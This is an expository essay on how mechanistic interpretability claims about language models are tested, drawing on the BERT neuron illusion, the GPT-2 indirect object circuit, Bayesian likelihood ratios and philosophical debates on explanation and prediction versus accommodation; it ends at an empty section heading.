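# Confirming a proposed mechanism for a model's behaviour when it has been tested only on the examples that suggested it

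## Proposed mechanisms in trained models and how they are tested

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computations that produce a trained neural network's behaviour. It usually produces mechanism claims, which are statements that specified internal parts of a model produce a behaviour through a given sequence of steps. Researchers tend to form such a claim by examining how the model handles a small set of inputs, and they often test it on the same inputs or close copies. The standards for these tests are still changing. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports recent calls for falsifiable and reproducible claims.

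### One neuron, several meanings

BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and each place in that list is a neuron. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) asked whether single neurons stand for ideas a person could name. They used a common method, which is to run a large collection of sentences through the model, pick a neuron, and read the sentences that give it the highest values. For neuron 221 in the last layer, they began with 164,246 questions from the website Quora. The top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs, such as one by Eric Clapton and another by Johnny Cash. From these sentences, one would conclude that the neuron detects questions about songs, or perhaps the grammatical form these questions share.

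They then ran Wikipedia passages through the same model and looked at the same neuron. The top sentences opened with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In a third collection, taken from novels, the top sentences described a character pulling something out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Each collection alone would have supported a confident description of neuron 221.

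To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues used four collections totalling 624,712 sentences. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern, without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons but in only 14 per cent of the random sets, so they were not just imagining the patterns. But they also both found a pattern in 82 per cent of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons that nobody had reason to think meaningful. Neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

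Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the effect to three sources. First, each collection covers its own narrow region of the space of possible sentences, and a simple classifier could tell from BERT's activations which collection a sentence came from. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together within a region, so the ten sentences that rank highest on almost any scale will include neighbours that resemble one another. Third, some annotators saw patterns far more readily than others. Some neurons do track something general, but far fewer than results from one collection suggest. In any single collection, the frequency of a common word rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron–word pairs. It rose in all four collections, or fell in all four, for only about 1.6 per cent. The researchers advised testing an interpretation on several datasets.

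Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, agree about the datasets but think it was also a mistake to look only at the inputs with the highest activations, because a description can fit all of those and still be wrong. They illustrate this with six pictures: two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Suppose a neuron activates on the dogs and the cat. Someone who sees only those three pictures will find "animal" as good a description as "pet", because all three show animals. Only the other three pictures reveal the error, because they show animals but don't activate the neuron.

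Reading a neuron's top inputs measures recall, the share of activating inputs that fit the description. It does not measure precision, the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the neuron. When Oikarinen and colleagues added random inputs to correct descriptions until they covered twice as many inputs, the recall score did not fall noticeably for any neuron they tested.

Both criticisms can be right about neuron 221, but testing them requires different additional inputs. Sentences from a second collection can show that the neuron also activates on something unrelated to songs. If some questions about songs leave the neuron at a low value, the description was too broad even for Quora.

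### The parts of a language model

Most mechanism claims concern more than one neuron, and describing them requires a few terms. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models of the GPT family predict the next token from the ones before it. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers, then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the list at each position and adds its output to it. At the end, the model turns the list at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most probable continuation. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they change with the input, whereas the model's weights are fixed after training.

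A layer contains two kinds of components, attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads move information between positions. At a given position, a head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, then gathers information from them in proportion to the weights. Researchers say that the head "attends to" a token when the weight there is large. MLPs transform the numbers at each position separately. Much of this research uses GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, 144 heads in total, and is tiny compared with current models.

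A model can be represented as a diagram in which the nodes are components and an arrow runs from one component to another if the output of the first feeds into the second. A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that is proposed to carry out a task. A claim about the mechanism must identify the components and also state what each one contributes and in what order.

To test whether a component matters, researchers change its output and see how the model's answer changes. Ablation replaces the output with zero, an average over many inputs, or its value from another input. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero is an arbitrary value, and that later components may depend on the output's usual level even when that level carries no information about the particular sentence. An average keeps the usual level and removes whatever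 varies across the averaged inputs, so the choice of inputs determines what the ablation removes.

In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two inputs and copies an internal value from one run into the other. For example, the inputs might be "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". If copying the output of one attention head from the Italian run into the French run moves the prediction from Paris towards Rome, then that output carries information the answer depends on. A refinement called path patching copies the value only along chosen connections, so the researcher can separate a head's direct effect on the answer from its effects through other heads.

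### Scoring a circuit

Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they can ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour is left. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance on a task that remains after this. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use the formula

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of performance averaged over a set of inputs, usually the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a wrong one. G is the full model, C is the circuit (the model with everything outside the circuit ablated), and ∅ is the empty circuit (the model with all the components in question ablated). Subtracting m(∅) excludes performance that the model would have even without the circuit.

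Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, the empty circuit 1.0 and the proposed circuit 3.4. Then f = (3.4 − 1.0) / (4.0 − 1.0) = 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8, so the circuit recovers 80 per cent of the full model's gain over the empty circuit. Dividing 3.4 by 4.0, without subtracting the baseline, would have given 0.85. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the empty circuit. The score can exceed 1 if the ablated parts were lowering the logit difference, and it falls below 0 if the circuit does worse than the empty circuit.

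The formula has no term for how a circuit works, so two researchers who agree on the components but disagree about what those components do will compute the same f. The score also applies only to the inputs over which m was averaged.

### The indirect object circuit

The best-known circuit in a language model concerns the task of identifying a sentence's indirect object. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the correct next word is "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. Wang and colleagues chose this task because it uses natural language but can be solved in three steps: find all the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They claimed that 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small carry out this procedure.

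At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before and where. Induction heads supply a similar signal less directly, relying on heads that attend to the previous token. At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) read this signal from the second "John" and pass it to the name mover heads. The signal lowers the weight that the name movers give to "John", so they attend to "Mary" instead and copy that name into the output. Two other heads lower the score of the correct answer, and Wang and colleagues only speculate about why. Eight backup heads do little until someone disables the name movers, and then take over their role.

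Nearly all the evidence for this account came from sentences that Wang and colleagues generated from 15 templates, each used with the names in either order. In one template, for example, two people go to a place and one gives the other an object. They filled the slots at random from 100 English first names and a short list of places and objects. On 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 Small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

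They found the heads by path patching on these sentences, replacing activations with those from copies of the same sentences that contained three unrelated names. They first located the heads that directly affected the answer, then the heads that influenced those, and so on back through the model. Activation patching on altered versions of the sentences showed what the four S-inhibition heads transmit. When both the position and the identity information in the patched signal indicated the wrong name, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favoured "John" about as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". This is good causal evidence about the four heads on sentences of this form.

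Wang and colleagues also scored the whole circuit on sentences from the templates. They ablated the heads outside the circuit by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, to 87 per cent of the full model's, and they reported this gap as the circuit's faithfulness without using an empty circuit as a baseline. They left all the MLPs in place, although GPT-2 Small fails at the task when every MLP after the first layer is ablated.

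Wang and colleagues did not treat 87 per cent as sufficient. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that push against the answer, came closer to the full model, within 0.1, even though by their account it left out parts that the model uses. They therefore added a test of completeness, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still performed alike. The two performed alike when the heads were chosen at random or a whole class at a time. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference, so the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit does not contain.

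When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, they expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They searched again on the same distribution of sentences, took the eight heads with the largest effect after the removal, and added these backup heads to the circuit they later scored. This was reasonable, but it means that they used the same templates to form the claim, revise it and test it.

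Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-2 Small outside their templates, on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again, a text with no names or grammar. The two previous token heads scored highest of all 144 heads at attending to the previous token. Two of the three duplicate token heads were among the top three at attending to an earlier copy of the current token, while the third did not stand out. These results support the roles of individual heads beyond the templates, but they do not show whether the heads work together as proposed.

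The other outside test checked a prediction of the proposed mechanism. If the model finds the answer by noticing which name is duplicated, then repeating the other name as well should confuse it. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. GPT-2 Small then preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, against 0.7 per cent on the ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not cause the errors. Because the prediction could have failed, this result is stronger evidence than another run on the templates would have been. It supports the claim that the model relies on duplicated names, but many arrangements of heads could produce that reliance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit, and that they do not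 fully understand what the heads do on them. Other researchers have since tested the circuit under different ablations and on reworded prompts.

### Motivating and fresh examples

In both cases, it matters which inputs came before the claim and which came after. Motivating examples are inputs the researchers examined while forming the claim about the mechanism, and fresh examples are inputs that played no part in forming or adjusting it. For the song interpretation of neuron 221, the motivating examples are the Quora questions at the top of the list, and the fresh ones are the Wikipedia passages. For the indirect object circuit, the motivating examples are the template sentences that Wang and colleagues patched and inspected, and the fresh ones are the sequences of random tokens.

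Sentences generated later from the same templates are harder to classify as old or new examples. With 100 names, 15 templates and two orders there are 297,000 possible sentences even before the places and objects vary, so no researcher will have seen most of the sentences in a later test. Yet they have exactly the same grammar, lengths and name positions as the sentences on which the claim was built. Methods that search for circuits automatically have a similar problem. As Rai and colleagues describe the usual procedure, researchers assemble a dataset to represent a task, rank the connections by their average effect across it, and keep the smallest set that reaches a target faithfulness, generally 80 per cent or more, on examples held out from the search. Holding examples out guards against a circuit that fits the quirks of particular sentences, but not against one that fits a pattern shared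 by the whole dataset. For the same reason, Oikarinen and colleagues ask that an explanation be evaluated on data disjoint from the data that produced it, and the BERT result suggests that the two sets should also differ in kind.

A proposed mechanism that explains the examples that suggested it, and holds up under ablation and patching on them, has passed a real test, since many candidate circuits would fail. However, the score on those examples does not show how much of the claim the result supports or what further evidence would confirm the mechanism.

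## Explaining a behaviour and confirming the explanation

A proposed mechanism explains a behaviour if the mechanism would produce it. Anyone can check this without running the model. For the sentence about Mary, John and the apple, the three steps that Wang and colleagues proposed give "Mary", which is also GPT-2 Small's answer, so the steps explain it. But they would give "Mary" even if the model reached that answer in some other way.

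Confirmation is a relation between evidence and the claim that the mechanism does operate in the model. Evidence confirms the claim against a rival mechanism if the evidence is more probable under the claim than under the rival. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable: it is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Bayes' rule then gives the effect on the odds, which are the probability of the claim divided by the probability of the rival:

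odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio above 1 moves the odds towards the claim, a ratio below 1 moves them towards the rival, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), the Bayesian theory of confirmation, which applies this rule, is now the dominant view and makes no reference to explanation. So a mechanism can perfectly explain a set of observations that do not favour it over a particular rival.

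### Two rules for one attention head

In an invented example, a researcher studies one attention head on ten prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The names vary, but the second one is always the one repeated. At the final word, the head always attends to the name in Mary's position. The researcher proposes that the head attends to the name that occurs once, and a colleague proposes that it attends to the name that comes first.

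Both rules explain all ten observations, because in these prompts the name that occurs once is also the name that comes first. Suppose that the head follows the true rule 90 per cent of the time and attends to the other name in the remaining 10 per cent. Each observation then has a probability of 0.9 under either rule. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1 for each prompt, so the odds between the rules stay the same no matter how many prompts with this name order we test.

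The ten prompts are still strong evidence against some rival explanations. If the rival is that the head attends to the most recent name, each observation has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and ten independent observations give 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to 1. The same evidence can be useless against a different rival, so it makes little sense to ask how well a result supports a mechanism without specifying the alternative.

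Now the researcher swaps the first two names: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to". If the head attends to the name that occurs once, it should attend to "Mary", and if it attends to the name that comes first, it should attend to "John". Each time the head attends to "Mary", that result is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 times as probable under "occurs once" as under "comes first". Three independent results like this give a combined ratio of 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1. Someone who started with even odds, and was sure that one of the two rules was right, would now give "occurs once" a probability of 729/730, or 99.9 per cent. Someone who started out thinking "comes first" was a hundred times more probable would now favour "occurs once" by about 7 to 1. If the head had attended to the first name on one of the three prompts, the combined ratio would have been only 9.

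The multiplication is valid only if the successes are independent. If the three prompts differ only in the object that John gives away, whatever produced the first success may guarantee the other two. In that case, those two add no evidence and the ratio stays at 9.

Wang and colleagues used every template with the names in both orders, so a rule based on the first name could not explain their results. This precaution took almost no extra work.

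### From a possible mechanism to the actual one

In *When mechanistic models explain*, the philosopher Craver calls an explanation at the stage of the first ten prompts a how-possibly model, meaning a conjecture about parts and activities that would produce the behaviour if the system had them. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, for instance, but most people do not multiply that way. A how-actually model describes the parts, activities and organisation that do produce the behaviour. How-plausibly models lie between the two and fit what researchers already know about the system's components.

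Craver's main case is a model of the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations from which they could derive the pulse's shape, its speed, the threshold for triggering it and several other features. One term in the equations, m³h, governs the flow of sodium through the cell's membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley pictured sodium passing through when three activating particles have moved into place and no inactivating particle blocks the way. If m is the probability that any one activating particle has moved into place, and h is the probability that no inactivating particle blocks the way, then m³h is the probability that sodium can pass.

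Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism", even though their proposed arrangement of particles explained the data and the equations it suggested predicted the nerve pulse accurately. They reasoned that quite different equations would probably have fitted the measurements just as well. They had chosen two variables for the sodium term because two were easier to fit than one, and another choice might have suggested a different arrangement of particles, or none.

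In the 1960s Bertil Hille, Clay Armstrong and others proposed that ions pass through protein channels with gates. Many colleagues thought this premature, and at annual meetings of the Biophysical Society prominent scientists would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare that it had no mechanistic implications. Biologists eventually settled the matter by isolating the channel proteins, sequencing them, recording the current through single channels, blocking them with drugs and altering them by mutation. Craver argues that parts are probably real when several independent methods detect them and when researchers can use them to change other parts of the system.

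He also recommends looking beyond the behaviour under normal conditions. Two proposed mechanisms can explain an ordinary pulse equally well but imply different results when a poison blocks the sodium channels. By-products also help to test a mechanism. For example, a very small charge moves across the membrane when a sodium channel opens. This has no apparent role in the cell's signalling, but a correct account of the channel has to accommodate it.

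Someone studying a language model starts from a better position than Hodgkin and Huxley because they don't have to infer that an attention head exists. Its weights are on disk, and software can record its output on any input. But the researcher's account of what each head does and how the heads work together is still conjectural. The three-step procedure for the indirect object task could therefore be a how-possibly model even though all 26 heads in the circuit are real.

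### The loveliest explanation and the likeliest

Researchers seldom calculate likelihood ratios. More often they argue that their mechanism is the best explanation of what they saw, which philosophers call inference to the best explanation, or abduction. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, gives a short defence of this reasoning. For example, an astronomer finds that a star's light is shifted towards red and concludes that the star is moving away, because the motion would best explain the shift. The shift is both what the astronomer is explaining and an essential part of the evidence for the explanation. Lipton considers this circularity harmless. If he is right, researchers commit no fallacy when they cite the examples that suggested a mechanism as support for it, although philosophers disagree about whether such evidence counts for less because the researcher used it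 to build the claim.

The "best" explanation can mean the likeliest, which is the one most probably true, or the loveliest, which is the one that would provide the most understanding if it were true. Lipton's example of a likely explanation that isn't lovely is that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power". This is almost certainly true but explains almost nothing. He argues that inference to the best explanation is an interesting theory only if "best" means loveliest, because saying that scientists infer the likeliest hypothesis doesn't explain how they decide which one is likeliest. On his account, they judge by loveliness: they look for a simple explanation that covers many phenomena precisely, specifies a mechanism and unifies things that seemed unrelated.

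Lipton offers this mainly as a description of how scientists reason, and he admits it is hard to justify. He asks, "Why should we suppose that ours is the loveliest of all possible worlds?" and replies only that any other method of induction would face a similar difficulty.

The psychological evidence is mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites studies in which people who could think of an explanation for a possible event overestimated the chance that it would happen. It also cites experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which people grossly overrated simple explanations compared with complicated ones. However, the philosopher Igor Douven found that people who gave more weight to explanatory considerations tended to judge probabilities more accurately. An explanation that would account well for a behaviour may therefore well deserve higher odds at the outset, but it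 is risky to favour simple explanations of trained networks. The three-step procedure is very simple, and no one would have predicted the backup heads from it.

Lipton's account is most useful where it connects explanation to contrasts. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and a good answer cites a cause that made the difference. He illustrates this with Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century physician who investigated childbed fever, an often fatal disease of women who had just given birth. Semmelweis considered epidemic influences in the surrounding districts, overcrowding, poor diet and rough treatment. But almost all the cases occurred in the first of the hospital's two maternity wards, so he could set aside any cause that was the same in both. One difference was that medical students came straight from autopsies to examine women in the first ward only.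 When he made the students disinfect their hands, women in that ward stopped contracting the fever.

Comparing the first ward with the second helped Semmelweis choose between bad diet and infected hands as explanations, and so did comparing cases before and after disinfection. More cases from the first ward would not have helped, because both explanations accounted for them. Similarly, changing the order of the names helps us choose between the two rules about the attention head.

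### The best of a bad lot

Bas van Fraassen raised the most influential objection to inference to the best explanation in 1989. People can only compare explanations that someone has thought of, and all of these may be false, so the best of them may be only "the best of a bad lot". *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, including van Fraassen, 1997) describes the problem as a missing premise. To conclude that the best available explanation is true, one must also assume that every explanation nobody has thought of is worse.

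In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén adapts an example from van Fraassen. Someone hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and the cheese disappears. The person considers an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of these explanations but still very improbable, and the person has not thought of a more likely one, a mouse.

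A third rule could also explain the results: the attention head might attend to whichever name differs from the last one mentioned. That rule selects "Mary" in both the order Mary, John, John and the order John, Mary, John. It therefore does as well as "occurs once" on all thirteen prompts, and the likelihood ratio between them is 1. The odds of 729 to 1 for "occurs once" over "comes first" still hold, but the probability of 99.9 per cent does not, because calculating it meant assuming that one of the first two rules was right. To separate the two surviving rules, the researcher needs a prompt with another order, such as Mary, John, Mary, John, where no name occurs once but "Mary" still differs from the last name.

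One reply to van Fraassen is to add the hypothesis that none of the others is true, so that the truth must be somewhere on the list. But "none of the above" makes no definite predictions. Dellsén considers a person who comes home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. A break-in would explain all this, whereas merely saying that there was no break-in explains none of it. If we chose between the two by explanatory quality, we would automatically choose any explanation over its denial. The likelihood ratio doesn't avoid this problem, because nobody can say how probable the ten observations would be if the head followed some unspecified other rule.

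Lipton also replied that scientists could not rank theories reliably unless their background theories were roughly true, and that they reached those background theories by the same kind of inference. He concluded that they must be fairly good at thinking of true explanations. Dellsén answers that "reliable" has two meanings. It can mean ranking theories by the available evidence, which scientists may do reliably without true background theories, since evidence can mislead. Geologists, for example, once had good evidence for fixed continents and against continental drift. It can also mean ranking theories by their closeness to the truth, but nobody can do that independently of the evidence. Even if Lipton's argument worked for mature sciences, it would give little reassurance in mechanistic interpretability, which has few established theories to draw on.

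More modest replies change the rule of inference. Alan Musgrave and Lipton required the best explanation to be good enough as well as better than its competitors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody has supplied a criterion for "good enough". Theo Kuipers proposed that someone who has only compared explanations should draw only a comparative conclusion, that the best one is closer to the truth than the others considered. A likelihood ratio is already comparative in this sense.

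Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, keeps the stronger conclusion but restricts when anyone may draw it. In his example, a man finds a mess in the kitchen he shares with two others and, already angry with one of them, blames that person without considering the other. The accusation is the best explanation he has thought of, but he has no right to believe it, because a moment's calm thought would have produced an equally good one. Davey therefore requires a justified belief that the explanation is the best of all those *easily available*, including those that a little reflection, a textbook or a knowledgeable friend would supply. Researchers can usually meet this condition only late in an inquiry, when they know the subject well.

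Davey's condition is demanding, but a researcher can act on it. "Comes first" is easily available to anyone who notices that the ten prompts share one word order, so the researcher was not entitled to believe "occurs once" after those ten, even if the colleague had said nothing. The condition does not protect against explanations that nobody can yet think of. Davey notes that general relativity was not easily available to the ancient Greeks, and he argues that their beliefs could be justified even if they were false.

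Collecting more evidence of the same kind does not add candidate mechanisms or distinguish between them. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, gives the example of the theory that bad air causes disease. Foul smells, stagnant water and crowding predicted outbreaks, and cleaning up a city often improved health, but all of this fitted germs as well as bad air. More cases of illness near sewers could not settle the question, which required evidence that separated foul air from exposure to particular microbes. McCormick argues that language models make the problem worse when scientists use them to propose hypotheses, because the models tend to reduce a large set of compatible mechanisms to one fluent story. "Coherence is not, by itself, scientific evidence," he writes. He asks anyone who claims a mechanism to state the assumptions that single it out, run a test on which the candidates differ, or report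 which candidates remain. Researchers have found trained models in which several competing circuits fit the same data.

### Explanations that generate predictions

An explanation can be satisfying without being true. Douglas argues in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* that scientists value explanations so highly because they help people think of new predictions, which then test the explanations. She contrasts this with the older and stronger view of Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who held in 1948 that explanation and prediction have the same logical form. For example, Newton's laws and the angle and force of firing explain a cannonball's path after the shot, and the same derivation would have predicted it beforehand.

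Critics soon found cases where explanation and prediction did not go together. Israel Scheffler pointed out that people can predict successfully without an adequate explanation. Norwood Russell Hanson argued that quantum mechanics explains single events that nobody could have predicted, even in principle, and Michael Scriven held that evolutionary biology explains the past without predicting the future. Douglas accepts that these criticisms defeated the older view. She requires only that an explanation lead to further predictions that someone can check, even if it did not predict the event it explains. Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots fails this requirement because it leads to no testable predictions about other animals.

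Her version copes well with the cases of explanation without prediction. Evolutionary theory predicts that nobody will find human fossils alongside those of *Tyrannosaurus rex*, and it predicts how similar the genes of different species should be, even though it may not predict which species will arise next. Quantum mechanics predicts how often decays occur among many atoms, although it does not predict when a particular atom will decay.

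Prediction without explanation is more troublesome. Craver uses several examples to show that accurate prediction is not enough for explanation. A person can predict the sunrise from a rooster's daily rhythm and fair weather from a barometer. Ptolemy's system of circles moving on circles predicted where the planets would appear, and Balmer's formula gives the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. These examples do not refute Douglas, who asks that explanations yield predictions but does not count everything that predicts well as an explanation. Intervening can quickly rule out some of them as explanations, since altering the rooster's internal clock does not change when the sun rises.

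The nerve equations are the harder case for Douglas. Hodgkin and Huxley's moving particles were an explanation that helped generate the equations, and the equations' predictions came true, but by Hodgkin and Huxley's own account this left the mechanism no better supported. A successful prediction therefore supports a mechanism only if its rivals did not predict the same thing. Douglas allows for this when she advises scientists whose competing accounts make identical predictions to look for ones that differ. Without that qualification, the researcher with ten prompts could have met her criterion with an eleventh prompt that kept the same order.

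Douglas also argues for preferring lovely explanations, those that are simple, broad and specific about causes, because they give researchers more to work with and so are easier to test. This is a better reason to prefer them than the hope that they are true. She warns against treating the feeling of understanding as evidence, citing J. D. Trout's argument that overconfidence and hindsight can produce the same feeling.

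A satisfying explanation can be worth having before anyone has confirmed it, provided that it is precise. Craver complains that words such as "encode", "inhibit" and "represent" often stand in for an activity that nobody has described. The claim that an attention head "processes names" has this problem, since it is hard to imagine a result that would count against it. A more precise claim is that the head attends to the name that occurs once, which implies where it should attend in almost any sentence with names in it.

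Precision also affects the odds. On the ten original prompts, the rule "occurs once" gives a probability of 0.9 to the head attending to the name that occurs once, while the vague claim that the head attends to one of the two names gives each name 0.5. Each success therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the precise rule by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and ten independent successes multiply them by about 357. Each failure would have divided them by 5. The vague claim isn't exposed to that risk, but only because it doesn't specify which name the head will attend to. With the precise rule, the researcher can write down, before running the model, which result they expect for John, Mary, John and which result would count against the rule.

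## Whether examples used to build an explanation can support it

The researcher who studied the attention head used the first ten prompts twice, first to think of the rule "occurs once" and then as evidence for it against a vaguer claim. Bayes' rule allows this, because a likelihood ratio does not depend on when or why someone thought of a hypothesis. Many philosophers and scientists have still suspected that the second use is illegitimate, or that the prompts would have counted for more if the researcher had proposed the rule before seeing them.

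Philosophers say that a hypothesis accommodates data if someone designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to. Predictivism is the view that predicted data confirm a hypothesis more strongly than accommodated data do. Its extreme form, the null support thesis, is that accommodated data do not confirm a hypothesis at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. William Whewell argued that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance and so must be true. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar", and he found it strange that scientists should give them much weight.

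Mayo (1996) opens *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence* with the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center in New York. Within a day, nineteen callers had claimed responsibility. They all called after the first news reports, so the fit between their claims and the known facts was very weak evidence that they were responsible. Within a week, investigators had found an identification number on a mangled piece of a truck chassis and used it to trace the man who had rented the vehicle. The investigators had also built their hypothesis from facts they already knew, but the piece of chassis was still excellent evidence for it.

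### Giere's argument

The philosopher Ronald Giere defended the null support thesis in the 1980s. One of his examples was Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light, which won a prize from the French Academy in 1819. When Fresnel constructed his theory, he already knew that bright and dark bands appear beside the shadow of a straight edge. Giere argued that Fresnel would not have considered any model that gave the wrong pattern for straight edges, so whatever model he put forward was almost certain to give the right pattern, whether or not the model was correct. The theory also implied a bright spot in the middle of certain shadows. Giere counted this surprising result as support because Fresnel had not built it into the theory.

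In Mayo's reconstruction, the argument has four steps:

1. A good fit between a hypothesis and data is a good test only if such a fit would be improbable were the hypothesis false.
2. If someone built the hypothesis to fit the data, a good fit was certain no matter what.
3. Therefore a good fit was certain even if the hypothesis is false.
4. Therefore the data do not test the hypothesis and give no evidence for it.

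John Worrall, another philosopher of science, made a similar argument. A theory may fit the facts precisely because it is true, by extraordinary luck, or because someone engineered it to fit, and we tend to overlook the last possibility. If the theory was engineered to fit, its success shows only that it is adaptable and its authors are clever.

Mayo answers Worrall with an imaginary trial. The prosecutor says that only the defendant's guilt could explain how well the evidence fits, from the twisted metal to the fingerprints. The defence replies that the investigators built their hypothesis to account for that evidence. This is true but does not help the defendant, because it explains why the hypothesis fits and leaves open whether the evidence rules out the other suspects.

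### Counterexamples from urns and averages

Howson (1990), in *Fitting your theory to the facts*, tests the null support thesis, which holds that data used to construct a hypothesis cannot support it, on an urn of black and white tickets in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ticket, notes its colour and puts it back, 1,000 times. Suppose that 620 of the draws are black, and the person then proposes that between 59 and 65 per cent of the tickets are black. Because the draws suggested this hypothesis, it was certain to fit them. But in 1,000 draws the observed proportion falls within about 3 percentage points of the true one about 95 per cent of the time, so the hypothesis is very well supported, and a second set of 1,000 draws would be no better evidence than the first.

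As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this works because a background theory already describes the experiment. Every draw has the same chance of being black, and only one number is unknown. The inference would fail without good reason to believe that theory.

Howson also thought that Giere had confused the experiment with its result. The hypothesis has a fixed content, so a particular result either contradicts it or does not, and it makes no sense to ask whether that result had a "chance" of refuting it. But the experiment could have had a different result, such as 400 black tickets, which would have contradicted the hypothesis that the person in fact proposed.

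Mayo uses a simpler example to find the faulty step. She averages her logic students' scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, and arrives at the hypothesis that the class average is 1121. The scores she used to construct the hypothesis also prove it, so it would be absurd to ask for further tests.

She argues that the error lies in the phrase "no matter what", which can mean two things. The fit was certain no matter what the data were, because if the scores had averaged 1090 she would have proposed 1090. But it was not certain no matter whether the hypothesis is true or false, since the hypothesis "1121" would not fit the scores of a class with a different average. The third step of Giere's argument depends on the second meaning, but a procedure can be certain to produce a hypothesis that fits and still never produce a false one.

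The same is true in less extreme cases. A pollster who finds that 45 per cent of a random sample approve of the president reports 45 per cent, plus or minus 3 points, for the whole population. A report made this way always fits the sample, but it is wrong about the population only about one time in twenty. Mayo contrasts this with a pollster who, whatever the sample shows, reports that at least half the population approves. That procedure is bad because it would give the same answer even if it were false.

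*Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts* (Mayo, 2014) describes the case that changed Mayo's mind on this question, in which another car had dented hers. She searched near the site of the accident for a car whose tail fin matched the dent and found one. The police then had its driver, Smith, back into her car again. The fin fitted perfectly and had silver paint chips on it. Mayo had picked out Smith because his car fitted the dent, but few other cars would have fitted it.

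These counterexamples refute the null support thesis as a general rule, but their hypotheses are modest. They concern a proportion, an average or the cause of one dent, and the data nearly determine the answer. Data seldom constrain a theory about unobserved causes so tightly. Mayo accepts that many methods of fitting a hypothesis to data are unreliable, and she judges each method by whether the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false.

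Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, shows that the thesis also has absurd consequences when a hypothesis is revised. Suppose a hypothesis predicts many results, and someone then modifies it to fit one more while still fitting the others. The modified version accommodates all the results, so the null support thesis implies that it has no support, while the original, which fits fewer results, remains strongly supported. Wang and colleagues would have been in this position when they added the backup heads they had missed to their circuit. The addition improved their account, and it would be strange if it had cancelled all the earlier evidence.

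Few philosophers now defend the null support thesis, which holds that evidence used to build a hypothesis gives it no support. Douglas and Magnus (2013) say in *State of the field* that predictivists have largely agreed since the late 1980s that accommodated evidence gives some support, and argue only that predicted evidence gives more.

### When evidence counts as new

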